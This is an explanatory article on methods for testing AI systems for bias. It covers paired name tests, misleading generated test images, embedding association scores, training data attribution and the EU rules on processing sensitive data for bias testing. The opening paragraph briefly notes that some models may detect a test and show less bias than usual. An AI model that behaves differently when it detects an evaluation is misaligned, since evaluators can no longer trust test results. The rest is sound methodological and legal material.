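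Paired tests isolate a cause better than most tests, but only for the detail that changes. Names suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender, so one pair of names proves little. A model can also pass a name test and fail another, as Törnberg's models did when they slightly favoured Black names but judged African American English harshly. Some models may detect the test and show less bias than usual. Outsiders can't always edit the case, so researchers who studied Facebook's job ads had to pair real vacancies that needed the same skills.

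### Why generated test pictures can mislead

Changing a person's group in a photograph is much harder than changing a name on a CV. Testers often have an image generator make both versions, but the generator may change the lighting, pose or background along with the group.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. It tested four programs that score picture quality, including the one that selected "aesthetic" pictures for Stable Diffusion's training. Xu made the skin lighter or darker in small steps in 54 generated pictures and 210 real photographs of faces, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged.

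On the generated faces, the aesthetic scorer gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On the real ones, it gave higher scores to lighter skin, but the difference was less than a sixth as large. The unedited photograph usually scored highest, and the score fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker. When Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin, the score fell by a similar amount, so the drop was mainly due to the editing.

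Generated and real pictures don't always give opposite results. Another scorer, PickScore, rated the unedited pictures highest in both sets, although editing lowered its scores less on real faces. Changing skin lightness is also not the same as changing race, which affects hair and facial features too, so the study doesn't refute earlier findings of racial bias in such scorers. A useful check to copy from the study is to add a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different background or a different hobby on a CV, and see whether the model reacts as strongly as it does to the change being tested.

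### Association tests on embeddings

Many models represent each word or picture as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training places items that appear in similar contexts close together, so testers can check the distances between them for stereotypes. Gebru and colleagues cite embeddings learned from news articles that completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To complete the analogy, the method subtracts the numbers for "man" from those for "computer programmer", adds those for "woman", and finds the word nearest the result.

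A more systematic test uses two lists of words, such as "she", "woman" and "daughter" against "he", "man" and "son". The tester measures how similar "manager" is to each word with the cosine, which CLIP also uses to compare pictures and captions. Suppose the average similarity is 0.20 for the female words and 0.28 for the male ones. If the standard deviation of all the similarities, a measure of their spread, is 0.08, the score is (0.20 − 0.28) / 0.08, or −1. With lists of equal length, the score can range from −2 to 2, and a negative score means that "manager" is closer to the male words. Girrbach and colleagues scored CLIP this way, using pictures of women and men in place of the two lists.

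These tests are quick and need no prompts, but they require access to the model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private. The result can change depending on which words the tester chooses. In newer language models, a word's embedding also depends on the sentence around it, so the tester has to choose sentences too.

The bigger weakness of embedding tests is that nobody uses an embedding directly. A chatbot whose embeddings link "manager" with men may have learned in post-training to write about female managers. Another may pass the test with these lists and still score women's CVs lower. An embedding test is therefore useful for finding associations worth investigating, but it predicts harm poorly.

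### Tracing an output to training examples

Suppose an image generator trained on the full collection draws a man when someone asks for a manager. Developers can use training data attribution to try to identify which examples are responsible. In principle, they could retrain the model without each picture in turn and see whether the output changes, but this is impossible with billions of pictures.

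Some methods instead estimate a training picture's effect on an output. Each training example slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The software calculates how a picture would change them, and which change would make the output more likely. It multiplies the two changes for each parameter and adds up the results. With only two parameters and changes of (0.2, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.06 − 0.01, or 0.05. A positive score means that training on the picture probably made the output more likely. Another method needs less computation and searches for training pictures that resemble the output, but a close resemblance doesn't prove that a picture had any influence.

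Attribution is better at explaining a copied photograph than a stereotype. If the generator reproduces one manager's portrait, a single training example may well be the cause. A tendency to draw managers as men comes from many pictures together, and removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Attribution estimates also describe small changes to a model, so they may fail when a developer removes thousands of pictures at once. Changing the balance of a whole category and retraining, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with CLIP-style models, gives more convincing evidence about a stereotype. Outsiders can rarely use either method on commercial models because they have neither the data nor the parameters.

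### Testing needs sensitive data

To count errors by ethnicity, a company has to know or guess people's ethnicity. European data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), forbids processing such information unless an exception applies. The ban covers "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A company can therefore count the women in its pictures of managers more easily than the Black women.

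Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to look for bias in high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications or place targeted job ads. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data for training and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must also suit the people and place the system is intended for. If a system screens applicants for management jobs in Germany, the natural reference population is therefore the people likely to apply there, and data that suits American applicants may not be enough.

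Article 10 also requires companies to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against those biases. It singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as Facebook's ad delivery does. But it sets no numerical threshold, so a company can't prove that it complies by reporting a Z of −0.1 or an index of 0.9.

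The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. All of them may process such data only where this is strictly necessary, and only under these conditions:

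- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

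The European Commission had proposed a looser test, under which the processing had to be necessary but not strictly necessary. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the strict necessity test. Legislators restored it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 4a applies alongside the GDPR. The GDPR allows exceptions for a substantial public interest, and the 2026 regulation declares that finding and correcting bias is such an interest. A company that relies on this exception must still follow the GDPR's other rules.

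Results like Xu's could help a company argue that synthetic pictures are not enough, but some of the conditions make good testing harder. The ban on sharing would probably keep the data from independent auditors, and the duty to delete it makes it harder to repeat a test after the next update. For systems that are not high-risk, the new article permits testing with sensitive data but doesn't require it.

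The permission has applied since 27 July 2026, well before the duty it supports. The same regulation postponed Article 10 for recruitment and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the first delay to missing technical standards and a shortage of approved bodies to check compliance. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
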